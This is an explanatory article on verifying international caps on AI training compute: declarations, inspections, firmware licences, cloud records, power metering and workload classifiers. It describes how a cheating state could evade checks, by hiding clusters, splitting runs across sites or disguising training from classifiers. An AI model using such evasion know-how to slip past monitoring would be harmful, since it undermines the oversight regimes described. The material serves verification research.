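# How long compute-governance verification takes to deploy, and what sets the pace

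## What has to be verified, and by what means

Compute governance means setting and enforcing rules on artificial intelligence through the chips and data centres that supply its computing power, or "compute". Governments already do this in a simple form. The United States, for example, decides which AI chips American firms may sell to China. More ambitious proposals would have states agree on limits to how companies build their most powerful systems. Each state would want to check whether the others were keeping the agreement. This checking is called verification.

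### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. Chips repeatedly pass text, images or other data through the model, measure how wrong its output is and adjust the weights slightly. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. Engineers measure both in operations, which are single additions or multiplications (called FLOP in the literature, for floating-point operation).

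Developers keep using more operations to train models because doing so has kept producing better ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Companies achieved this growth by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of findings, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations.

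One example of a rule is a cap that forbids any party from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. That is twice the compute used to train Grok 4. On Epoch AI's trend, training compute doubles about every five months, so the cap would constrain a developer that kept to the trend, since it has already passed that level.

The hardware needed to exceed the cap can be estimated roughly from Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of account. It has a rated peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format long standard for training. If it sustains 40% of that, one chip would need about 80,000 years to reach the cap, and 100,000 chips would need about ten months. Coarser number formats would shorten these times, perhaps by half, but exceeding the cap would still require a large computing facility.

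*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard case for compute governance, argues that chips are a better target for regulation than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are out. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power: 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Access to chips can be restricted, since whoever holds a chip decides who uses it. An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed. Chips also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the current bottlenecks: the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them.

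With so few sellers, a government can control chips at the point of sale. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Renting lets a customer train a model without buying chips, and in November 2026 Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers.

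Operations are only a proxy for what a model can do, though. Algorithms improve every year, so the same ability takes fewer operations, and a cap fixed today covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept this and doubt that anyone can keep a fixed limit in place indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while societies prepare defences against the capabilities that will spread later.

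### Why the example caps training

A rule could instead govern how people use models, as most product regulation does. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but think they would be too weak alone, for two reasons. First, although training still needs an industrial-scale computing facility, a single copy of a model runs on comparatively few chips, so a regulator will not find every copy, least of all a stolen one. Second, some harms do not scale with use, since a model can do serious damage by designing a pathogen once.

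Verification is difficult because the same chips do both jobs. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A large data centre running at full capacity is therefore not evidence of a violation, since nearly everything inside it may be legal under the cap.

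### Verification, enforcement and the two kinds of opponent

Verification detects violations, while enforcement responds to them with measures such as sanctions, export controls or a matching breach by the other side. In nuclear control, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance but leaves enforcement to states, referring apparent breaches to them mainly through the UN Security Council. Some proposed hardware would combine the two, such as a chip that stops working unless it receives regular confirmation that its owner is complying. Baker and colleagues are wary of this because whoever issues the confirmation could shut down somebody else's data centres. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

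The difficulty of verification depends mostly on who is being checked. A domestic regulator checks a company, and can use courts, auditors and its power to demand documents. In an agreement between rival states, the operator may be the state itself or a company the state is covering for. That state controls the border, the grid and the police, and can punish employees who talk.

A state or company may also refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that states fear exposing weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, and companies fear losing the methods that keep them ahead. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, cites the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban as a precedent. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Moscow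 offered only three because every inspection was also a chance to spy. The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests. A cap on AI training is likely to cause a similar dispute, because the records that would prove compliance are close to those a competitor would most like to steal.

No such cap exists between the United States and China. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but President Trump said that America would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). According to Bessent, they agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither step limits training. Trump's adviser David Sacks was sceptical, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026),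 a joint group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more hopeful. They hold in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the room for cooperation. Sacks's point about trust is hard to dispute, but it is too early to judge his claim about verification, because nobody has yet built or tested many of the tools.

### Declared and undeclared computing

In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, operators ("Provers") confidentially report which large clusters they own and what they ran on them. The verifier then checks that the declared computing is what the operator says it is and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared computing. If both checks succeed, all large-scale computing (thousands of high-end chips working for several months) complies.

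Each task has two parts because there are two ways to fail it. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 8×10²⁶ operations, safely under the cap.

The declaration may be false. The run may actually have taken 2×10²⁷ operations, or the operator may have labelled part of the training as customer traffic. So the verifier has to confirm that the declared process produced the model, for example by rerunning random segments and checking whether the results match. Baker and colleagues label this 1.A.

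A declaration may also be accurate and still describe a breach. Checking for this (1.B) can be the hard part of verifying other rules. If a rule requires a model to pass a safety test, for example, someone needs a test that works. For a cap, the check only requires adding up operations, but the cap's wording can leave a loophole. An operator could train a model to just under the limit and then keep improving it under another name. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this later training.

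The next possibility (2.A) is that the operator uses a known data centre for a run it never declares. To detect this, the verifier estimates how much work the site's chips could have done that year and checks that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. This requires precise measurement. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A run that reached the cap would take up only about 5% of Colossus 2's yearly capacity, so a verifier whose measurements were off by 5% could miss the entire violation. Baker and colleagues say that monitors outside the chip suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction does no great harm, but at a site this big, a small fraction is enough to reach the cap.

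Last, the operator may have a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about (2.B). How serious this is depends on how high the training cap is. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a cap on training: two at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The times below use the same 40% assumption, and the last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what outsiders can see if nobody is trying to hide the building.

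| Size of site, in H100s | Time to 10²⁷ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁴ | What shows from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 3 days | 7 hours | Very large plant, hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 1 month | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers; satellites mostly find it |
| 1,000 | 80 years | 10 months | 1 month | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 800 years | 8 years | 10 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

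If the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, a single site small enough to escape satellite detection is nearly useless for exceeding it, but if the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a shipping container of chips is enough. The 10,000-chip threshold for satellite detection rests on one open-source study of satellite images, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a state that tries to hide its chips might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 of them, and operators are getting better at training one model across many scattered sites.

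Sales records can identify the owners of most frontier chips, but not all of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further digging would leave about a million unaccounted for. If each of those matched an H100 and one party had gathered them all, they would reach the cap in about a month. Most of the missing chips probably belong to small, innocent buyers, but sales records alone cannot rule out this worst case. Declarations from the best-known laboratories would not be enough either, since others hold much of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. New chips are easier to account for. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to search for hidden stock only once, at the start of the agreement.

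A cheater needs only one of these four routes, so Baker and colleagues treat a regime's chance of catching a violation as roughly that of its weakest check. This is also a good test of any proposal. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator must later produce declared work that matches it. This addresses 1.A and 2.A and supplies evidence for 1.B, but the paper excludes hidden clusters entirely from its scope.

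### Six layers and five families

Baker and colleagues, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, propose to cover the four checks several times over, with six layers of verification. Each layer is a complete set of similar mechanisms that, fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own. The six are security features inside the AI chips; network taps, which read the data passing between chips; sensors for things like power draw, combined with rerunning samples of the declared work; whistleblower programmes; staff interviews; and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues also list 15 supplements, such as satellite images and financial audits, that a determined cheat could get around or that cover too little.

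The layers depend on each other more than the scheme implies. For example, locking chips against forbidden use does nothing about older chips until someone has found them by other means. Baker and colleagues say cheaters will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Only the layers that depend on people could give some assurance without much preparation.

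Sorting the mechanisms by what somebody has to install is more useful for estimating how soon a government could have any of them. There are roughly five families.

Inspections and staff reports need the least equipment. Inspectors visit data centres and count chips, and employees answer questions or come forward on their own. These methods can help with all four checks, but how well they work depends on access and on how many people a violation must involve.

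Utilities already record, for commercial reasons, who draws ten megawatts day and night, and cloud companies record who rents which chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers give notice of a large training run and the cloud company confirms the notice before releasing the chips.

Software location checks estimate where a chip is from how quickly it responds to a signed message. They help show that chips have not been moved to a hidden site, but they do not show what the chips are computing.

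Retrofitted monitors are devices, such as network taps and tamper-detecting power meters, that technicians attach to data centres already in use. They apply mainly to declared sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that power and bandwidth meters cannot show what happens inside the computation.

Features built into a chip might sign a record of the code and data it ran or, in the most ambitious designs, block forbidden work altogether. The verifier then has to trust the chip and everyone who designed and made it, and a hardware flaw usually remains for the life of the chip.

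## When a mechanism counts as deployed

Writers on AI verification often call a tool "deployable" without saying what would count as deploying it. An engineer may mean that a test unit works, while a diplomat may mean that the tool would catch a rival state trying to cheat, which can come years later. Any estimate of lead time, the time from the decision to use a mechanism until someone can rely on it, therefore needs a stated end point.

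Published estimates use four end points, mostly without labelling them. A working prototype performs its function under conditions its builders chose. A product in production is one that customers can order and the manufacturer will support. Wide coverage means the mechanism reaches most of the relevant computing power. Assurance against a hostile state means the verifier has good reason to expect to detect cheating, even by an operator with a government's money and laboratories.

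### One mechanism, four dates

The operating licence is a useful test case because researchers have estimated how long several of its stages would take. A chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, would check for a signed digital permit and slow or stop the chip when the permit ran out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a permit could cover a set number of operations or a set period, and that someone could carry it on a drive into a site with no internet connection. Under a cap of 10²⁷ operations, permits counted in operations would give the verifier an upper limit on how many each licensed chip had performed.

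In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Petrie called these figures rough because details of the chips' architecture are not public. Petrie also reasoned that the firmware change is probably simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because licensing does not require distinguishing one kind of work from another.

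Production takes longer because the chipmaker has to test the firmware on each model it sells and then support it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing a firmware licence and bringing it into use on current chips would take one to three years, given political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely are an obvious place to start. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends early firmware licences for these chips as an extra precaution.

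Firmware has a large advantage over new hardware in coverage because it can go onto chips already in use. But the owner has to install it and leave it in place. An owner could put the old version back unless the chip prevents this, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the protection on Nvidia's H100 is secure enough.

A feature that needs new chips spreads only as fast as those chips' share of computing power grows. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that delay makes such features less useful, because manufacturers are producing more and more chips without them. But fast growth in computing power also helps new features spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, a feature present in every chip made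 from today would cover 90% of all computing power by then. The other 10% would be today's entire installed base, which could still leave room for a great many violations.

Assurance is harder still. Scher and Thiergart think a firmware licence is very unlikely to be secure against a state, although security cameras and other tamper-evident measures might compensate where inspectors have physical access. In a later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie accepts that a sophisticated physical attack could exploit a single point of failure in the firmware design. To address this, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across future chips, with each block independently checking for a valid permit.

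That remedy requires a new chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to give AI chips adequate hardware security. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment and attributes that figure to the same CNAS report. The total is five and a half to eight years.

The operating licence is three months away under one definition of "deployed" and up to eight years away under another. The firmware version that arrives first may never give assurance by itself, so CNAS would move in stages from firmware to tamper-evident chips with occasional inspections, and later to tamper-proof chips that reduce the need for inspections. States that admit inspectors could stop at tamper-evident chips. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard in any case, because a state that attacks its own chips then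 risks leaving evidence for an inspector to find.

### Why a readiness level is not a date

Many assessments grade how mature a technology is instead of estimating timelines in years. They usually use the nine-step technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which NASA devised in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was fit to fly. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the concept can work, and at level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 7, it has worked in the actual operating environment. At level 9, the system has proven successful in use.

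Ansari adapts this scale to sort 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four tiers:

- **Currently deployable** (levels 7 to 9): functional prototypes or production systems exist.
- **Near-term** (levels 4 to 6): engineers have work to do, but no fundamental research is necessary.
- **Requires R&D** (levels 2 and 3): the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative** (level 1): there is a concept and no clear way to build it.

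In Ansari's summary table, eight of the 20 mechanisms have at least one variant in the top tier. Most of the eight, such as keeping billing records or controlling exports, are things that companies or governments already do for other reasons. Ansari classes only one of them, physical inspection, as a verification mechanism.

The top tier combines two of the four meanings, because both prototypes and products qualify. A top-tier rating can also hide how far a mechanism is from providing assurance. Workload classification, for example, uses signals such as power draw and network traffic to infer whether chips are training a model. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, and Ansari rates the technique as currently deployable where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, so Ansari rates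 it a tier lower for that use. Both ratings are reasonable, because a readiness level describes a technology in a particular setting. Inspection has the same problem. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose most demanding level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, and the framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

Even a correct level does not show how long a mechanism will take to reach the next one. That depends on money, staff and whether anyone knows how to solve the remaining problem. Scher and Thiergart give both a feasibility rating and an estimate in years. "High" feasibility means that they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" means that some innovation is necessary, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They rate software location checks "high" but estimate two to four years, while they rate the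 firmware licence "medium" and estimate one to three. Location checks may have the longer estimate partly because they depend on each chip keeping a cryptographic key secret, and it is unclear whether current chips can do so against a physical attack.

Barnett and colleagues rate 35 possible interventions on a simpler scale, without giving dates. "High" means no technological hurdles, "medium" means that real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" means that not even a functional prototype exists. They rate periodic inspections of data centres "high", which is fair as a judgement of technology, but the rating does not help a government estimate how long it would take to negotiate access or train inspectors.

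Experts often appear to disagree because they have different end points in mind. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes country-level location checks as "implementable immediately", while Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-enabled location tracking "low". Both assessments could be right, because they concern different uses. The CNAS paper is about finding out whether an exported chip has ended up in China, and a check that catches ordinary smugglers has some value for that. Barnett and colleagues have in mind secure hardware that could support a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development.

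### The published estimates compared

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, and their summary chart allows five years of such effort. Their end point is demanding because they assume that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might cover even that work.

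The table lists this estimate with the others. The third column gives each estimate's apparent end point, since few are stated outright.

| Source | Estimate | What counts as deployed | Condition | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrie | 3 months, or 6 for a more robust version | Prototype | Access to details of the chip | Author's rough judgement, with Nvidia's mining limit as a comparison |
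| CNAS (*Secure, Governable Chips*) | 18 months to 4 years | A secure design, before wide coverage | Leading chip firms do the work | Authors' judgement, starting from features already on sale |
| Scher and Thiergart | From under 1 year to 5 years, by mechanism | In use; some figures for new chips include wide coverage | Political will as after 11 September | Quick judgements after reading and talks with experts |
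| Harack and colleagues | "Within a few years" | Wide coverage with assurance | Serious effort, for five years in their chart | Literature review and informal conversations |
| Barnett and colleagues | High, medium or low; no dates | Prototype or product | None | Authors' preliminary best estimates |
| Ansari | Four tiers; 6 to 8 years or more for the most critical mechanisms | Prototype or product for the tiers, wide coverage for the years | Development begins soon | Author's reading of earlier papers; the years come from CNAS |

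None of the figures in years is based on a completed project of the same kind. Only some of the readiness ratings, such as those for billing records and export controls, are based on systems that have been built. The closest precedent for any of the figures is Petrie's comparison with the mining limit, which Nvidia did not design to withstand attacks by a state. CNAS noted that chips already on sale had many of the necessary features, but that commercial versions are not usually meant to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

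The remaining figures are expert judgement. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates and call their assumptions very optimistic. Ansari acknowledges not formally surveying experts, and adds that classified or proprietary work may be further ahead than the open literature suggests.

The six works are also not independent. Scher is an author of three of them, and Aarne of two. Scher and Thiergart thank Petrie and Harack, among others, for discussion or feedback. Ansari draws on CNAS for the years and cites Barnett and colleagues on the readiness of on-chip mechanisms. Agreement among the six is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent works would be.

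Most of these numbers are also hard to convert into dates, because they are durations counted from whenever work starts. CNAS published its range of 18 months to four years in January 2024. If leading firms had started immediately and met the shortest estimate, they would have finished in mid-2025. In April 2026, Ansari still gave the same range for work yet to be done.

This matters for Ansari's main warning that the mechanisms may arrive too late. Governments can demand new chip features most easily while a handful of firms make all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. Counting from April 2026, development alone would finish between late 2027 and spring 2030, well before then. Adding four years for coverage gives a range of late 2031 to spring 2034, which overlaps with the expected end of that period. Most of the urgency thus comes from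 the four years, a single borrowed figure for how quickly new chips replace old ones.

Harack and colleagues give a much shorter time for part of their scheme, suggesting that focused efforts might design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months. But they also say that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing them in networks at scale. "Several months" is probably best read as the time to a first working installation, and "a few years" as the time to a system that rival states could rely on.

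### Steps in sequence and in parallel

Estimates also differ in which steps they include. Scher and Thiergart assume that strong political will removes most other delays, so their estimates are mostly research and development time. A government making a plan has to add those delays back. How much they lengthen the schedule depends on whether the steps run in sequence, in which case their durations add up, or in parallel, in which case only the longest affects the finishing date.

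Suppose that two governments decide to monitor each other's data centres with a device that does not yet exist. Engineers need 12 months to develop it. Diplomats need 18 months to negotiate the terms of access, and they start on the same day as the engineers. Installation then takes six months, and acceptance testing, in which both sides check that the installed devices work, takes three. The lead time is

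max(12, 18) + 6 + 3 = 27 months.

If extra money halves development to six months, the total is still 27 months, because installation has to wait for negotiations to finish. Project managers call the chain of steps that sets the finishing date the critical path, and here it consists of negotiation, installation and testing. Development could overrun its original twelve months by six without delaying completion.

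Halving the negotiation to nine months shortens the total by only six months, to 21, because development then becomes the longer of the two steps. To save more time, the governments would have to speed up development as well.

This assumes that the engineers can start on the first day. If nobody will pay for the device until the governments sign an agreement, the four steps run one after another and take 18 + 12 + 6 + 3 = 39 months, and halving development time then saves six months. It seems more likely that the engineers would do most of the work early but could not settle the design until the negotiators agreed on what the device may record. If four months of development have to wait for that decision, the total is 31 months.

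Real mechanisms combine parallel and sequential work. For network taps, Baker and colleagues list three main pieces of unfinished work: methods for analysing the traffic, the taps themselves, and small computing clusters that both sides can trust. Separate teams could work on these at the same time, at least at first. For features inside the chip, they list developing thoroughly vetted security designs and adopting those designs in leading chips. A design must be ready before it can be adopted, so more of this work is sequential.

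Uncertainty lengthens the expected time to complete parallel steps. Suppose development in the first example is equally likely to take six months or 24. Installation can then begin after 18 months, when the negotiation ends, or after 24, when development ends. The average is 21 months, which makes the expected lead time 30 months. A planner who uses only the average development time of 15 months will miss this and again arrive at 27, because 15 months is still shorter than the negotiation.

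## Inspections, records and power monitoring

Some ways of checking compliance with a rule on AI chips need only existing equipment and staff. These methods take little or no time to develop, and most of the wait is for permission. A domestic regulator can obtain permission by law, while rival states have to negotiate it.

### Declarations, chip counts and cameras

A declaration lists an operator's data centres, the chips in each one and the large jobs they ran. Operators already hold most of this information, since they track their assets and bill their customers. Before anyone can rely on declarations, the parties have to agree on which chips count, how small a site must be to go unreported, and who may read the declarations. US export controls already distinguish AI chips from other chips, so negotiators could start from that definition.

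Inspectors check the list by visiting the sites, counting the chips and examining them for tampering. They can leave cameras behind to show whether anyone removes chips between visits. States could do this "almost immediately" once they agree to admit inspectors, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's digest of the Scher and Thiergart paper it published. That estimate excludes the time needed to recruit and train inspectors.

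Inspectors may not have to check every chip. Suppose a site declares 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers of eight. If 2% of the servers were missing, an inspector who checked 150 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. The thousand missing chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations in a month, but they would be unlikely to exceed a cap of 10²⁷.

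The number of sites may be a bigger problem than the number of chips, because inspectors might have to keep monitoring even fairly small data centres. One visit could confirm that a site is too small for a forbidden run, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that ruling out sites this way will work for long, because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. A state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to split up its training like this.

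A chip count shows only what a site could do. Wasil, Reed and colleagues write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that data-centre inspections will probably not detect forbidden training unless the chips keep logs of their activity. Without logs, an inspector who finds 50,000 chips running at full power learns very little about what they computed last month.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

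Some employees know what the chips computed. To hear from them, a government needs a secure reporting channel and legal protection for those who use it, and preferably a reward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010, as a precedent. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three whistleblowers who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million.

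A country with a programme like this could probably extend it to AI as fast as it can pass a law, but a rival state may physically or digitally block its employees from contacting a verifier. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. If everyone in a certain job has to attend, attending doesn't identify anyone as an informant. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on who picks the interviewees and whether an official may sit in the room, and disagreement on either point could delay a deal.

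Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but they call the effectiveness of both whistleblowing and interviews unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people lie. Nobody can measure these factors in advance, so a verifier would struggle to say how much assurance to draw from a year in which neither measure reveals a violation.

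### What cloud companies already record

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has useful evidence about the developer's computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines how such companies could help regulators. They already record which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, because they bill for it, and customers can hardly falsify those records. They also monitor power use and traffic between servers to keep the service running. Six cloud companies, interviewed between October 2023 and February 2024, said they often collect and study such data.

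Billing records alone give a ceiling on what a customer can have done:

operations = chips × rated speed × share of rated speed achieved × time.

The estimated length of a run depends heavily on the inputs. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, assuming they achieve 34% of their rated speed. With the H100's usual rating of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same number of chips running at 34% would take about 57 days.

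A government would still have to impose a duty to report, set a common format and settle how the reports fit with privacy law. It would also need someone to add up the reports from different companies, because a customer could split a run among several of them and stay below the threshold at each. The largest gap, which Ansari points out, is that these records do not cover chips that companies own and run themselves. A developer with its own data centre writes its own records, so the verifier would rely on the party it is trying to check.

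### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Wasil and colleagues expect the same approach to work on data centres, because commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across, such as cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. A state with access to such images could begin at once, and its analysts would mainly need time to catalogue known sites so that they could spot new ones.

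An operator can try to evade imaging by building underground or pumping the heat into a lake. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement could forbid such interference, as the START nuclear treaties did. Even a clear image can only reveal an undeclared building, not what the chips inside are doing.

### Power readings at three distances from the chip

Electricity use is the most promising existing signal because every operation draws power. The meter's location and sampling rate determine what its readings can show.

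| Meter | What the verifier must arrange | Typical detail | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility's billing meter | A legal order or an agreement to share data | One reading every 15 to 60 minutes | How large a load is and how steady |
| Verifier's own meter at the facility's input | Access, installation and protection against tampering | Several readings a second | The rhythm of a training run, if nothing smooths it out |
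| Sensors at each rack or on each chip's power cable | Access to every monitored rack or server, and many more devices | From several to millions of readings a second | Which chips are busy and, on the cable, the phases of a single training step |

The order in which a government could deploy these forms of power monitoring is clearer than the dates. Utility data come first, because the meters are already in place and a domestic regulator only has to demand the readings. A rival state's government, however, controls its own grid and could falsify the readings. Metering a facility directly takes longer but requires few devices. Sensors near the chips would probably come last, because they number in the thousands.

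Suppose that a billing meter shows a steady 100 megawatts. Cooling and power conversion use some of it, so say that 80 megawatts reach the servers. If each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.6 kilowatts, the site has

80,000 kW ÷ 1.6 kW = 50,000 chips.

If 50,000 chips are each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of that, together they perform 2×10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, they would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the United States briefly required developers to report training runs. They would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁷.

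The meter measured only the first number in this calculation. The rest are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, roughly the figure for H100s before cooling, the same reading implies 64,000 chips and 45 days. The assumed share of rated speed affects the answer even more. A verifier who wants a guaranteed upper limit cannot assume 40%, because a cheater may achieve more. If the 50,000 chips ran at full rated speed, they would reach 10²⁷ operations in under eight months instead of 19.

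The calculation also assumes that the chips are training a model. A site drawing a hundred megawatts could just as well be serving a popular chatbot, and Ansari lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling among the other jobs that draw power in much the same way. Inspectors can use billing-meter data at this level of detail to identify sites whose power use needs explaining, but not to check the operator's explanation.

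### Telling training from other work

Workload classifiers are meant to fill this gap by inferring what a chip is doing from signals such as power draw. Policy papers quote an accuracy of 95% for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* takes that figure from a 2022 paper by Weiss and colleagues, who trained classifiers on records from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

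The design of that dataset limits what the figure can mean. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers ran 3,430 jobs on the cluster and labelled each with the neural network it used, one of 26 variants from ten families. A classifier received about a minute of readings, such as memory use, temperature and power draw, and had to name the variant. The best classifier in the paper was right 93% of the time. On the first minute of a job, the best accuracy was only 83%, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

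All the labelled jobs were training runs, and the people running them had no reason to disguise them. A classifier could therefore score 95% on this data without distinguishing training from inference, let alone detecting disguised training. Ansari cites the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the data don't support that claim.

*Governing Through the Cloud* adds that real clusters run a wider mix of jobs and that a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. If ten of 10,000 jobs were illegal and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 500 false alarms to catch those ten.

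Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Several papers have since begun to report them, and they also test detection when the operator tries to hide the training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already report, including power and temperature, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it separated training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other runs. Rahman and Tajdari then devised 20 families of disguises for training runs and tested the classifier on each family after fitting it to the others. It averaged 92%, but fell to 43% on the hardest disguise.

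This method needs no new equipment, so a cloud company could start using it to monitor its customers fairly soon. It does not suit one state checking another, because the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari accept that chips would first need hardware protection against false readings.

A verifier can avoid this problem by using its own sensor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, taking ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognizable mainly by a short dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

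The most effective disguise was to fine-tune only a small set of added weights and run long stretches of inference between the brief updates. The classifier detected this disguise 48% to 88% of the time when its training data did not include it. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, even when they went undetected.

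Installing probes on every chip would be a large task. A single meter at the facility's input would be far simpler, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Inference does not produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive at random.

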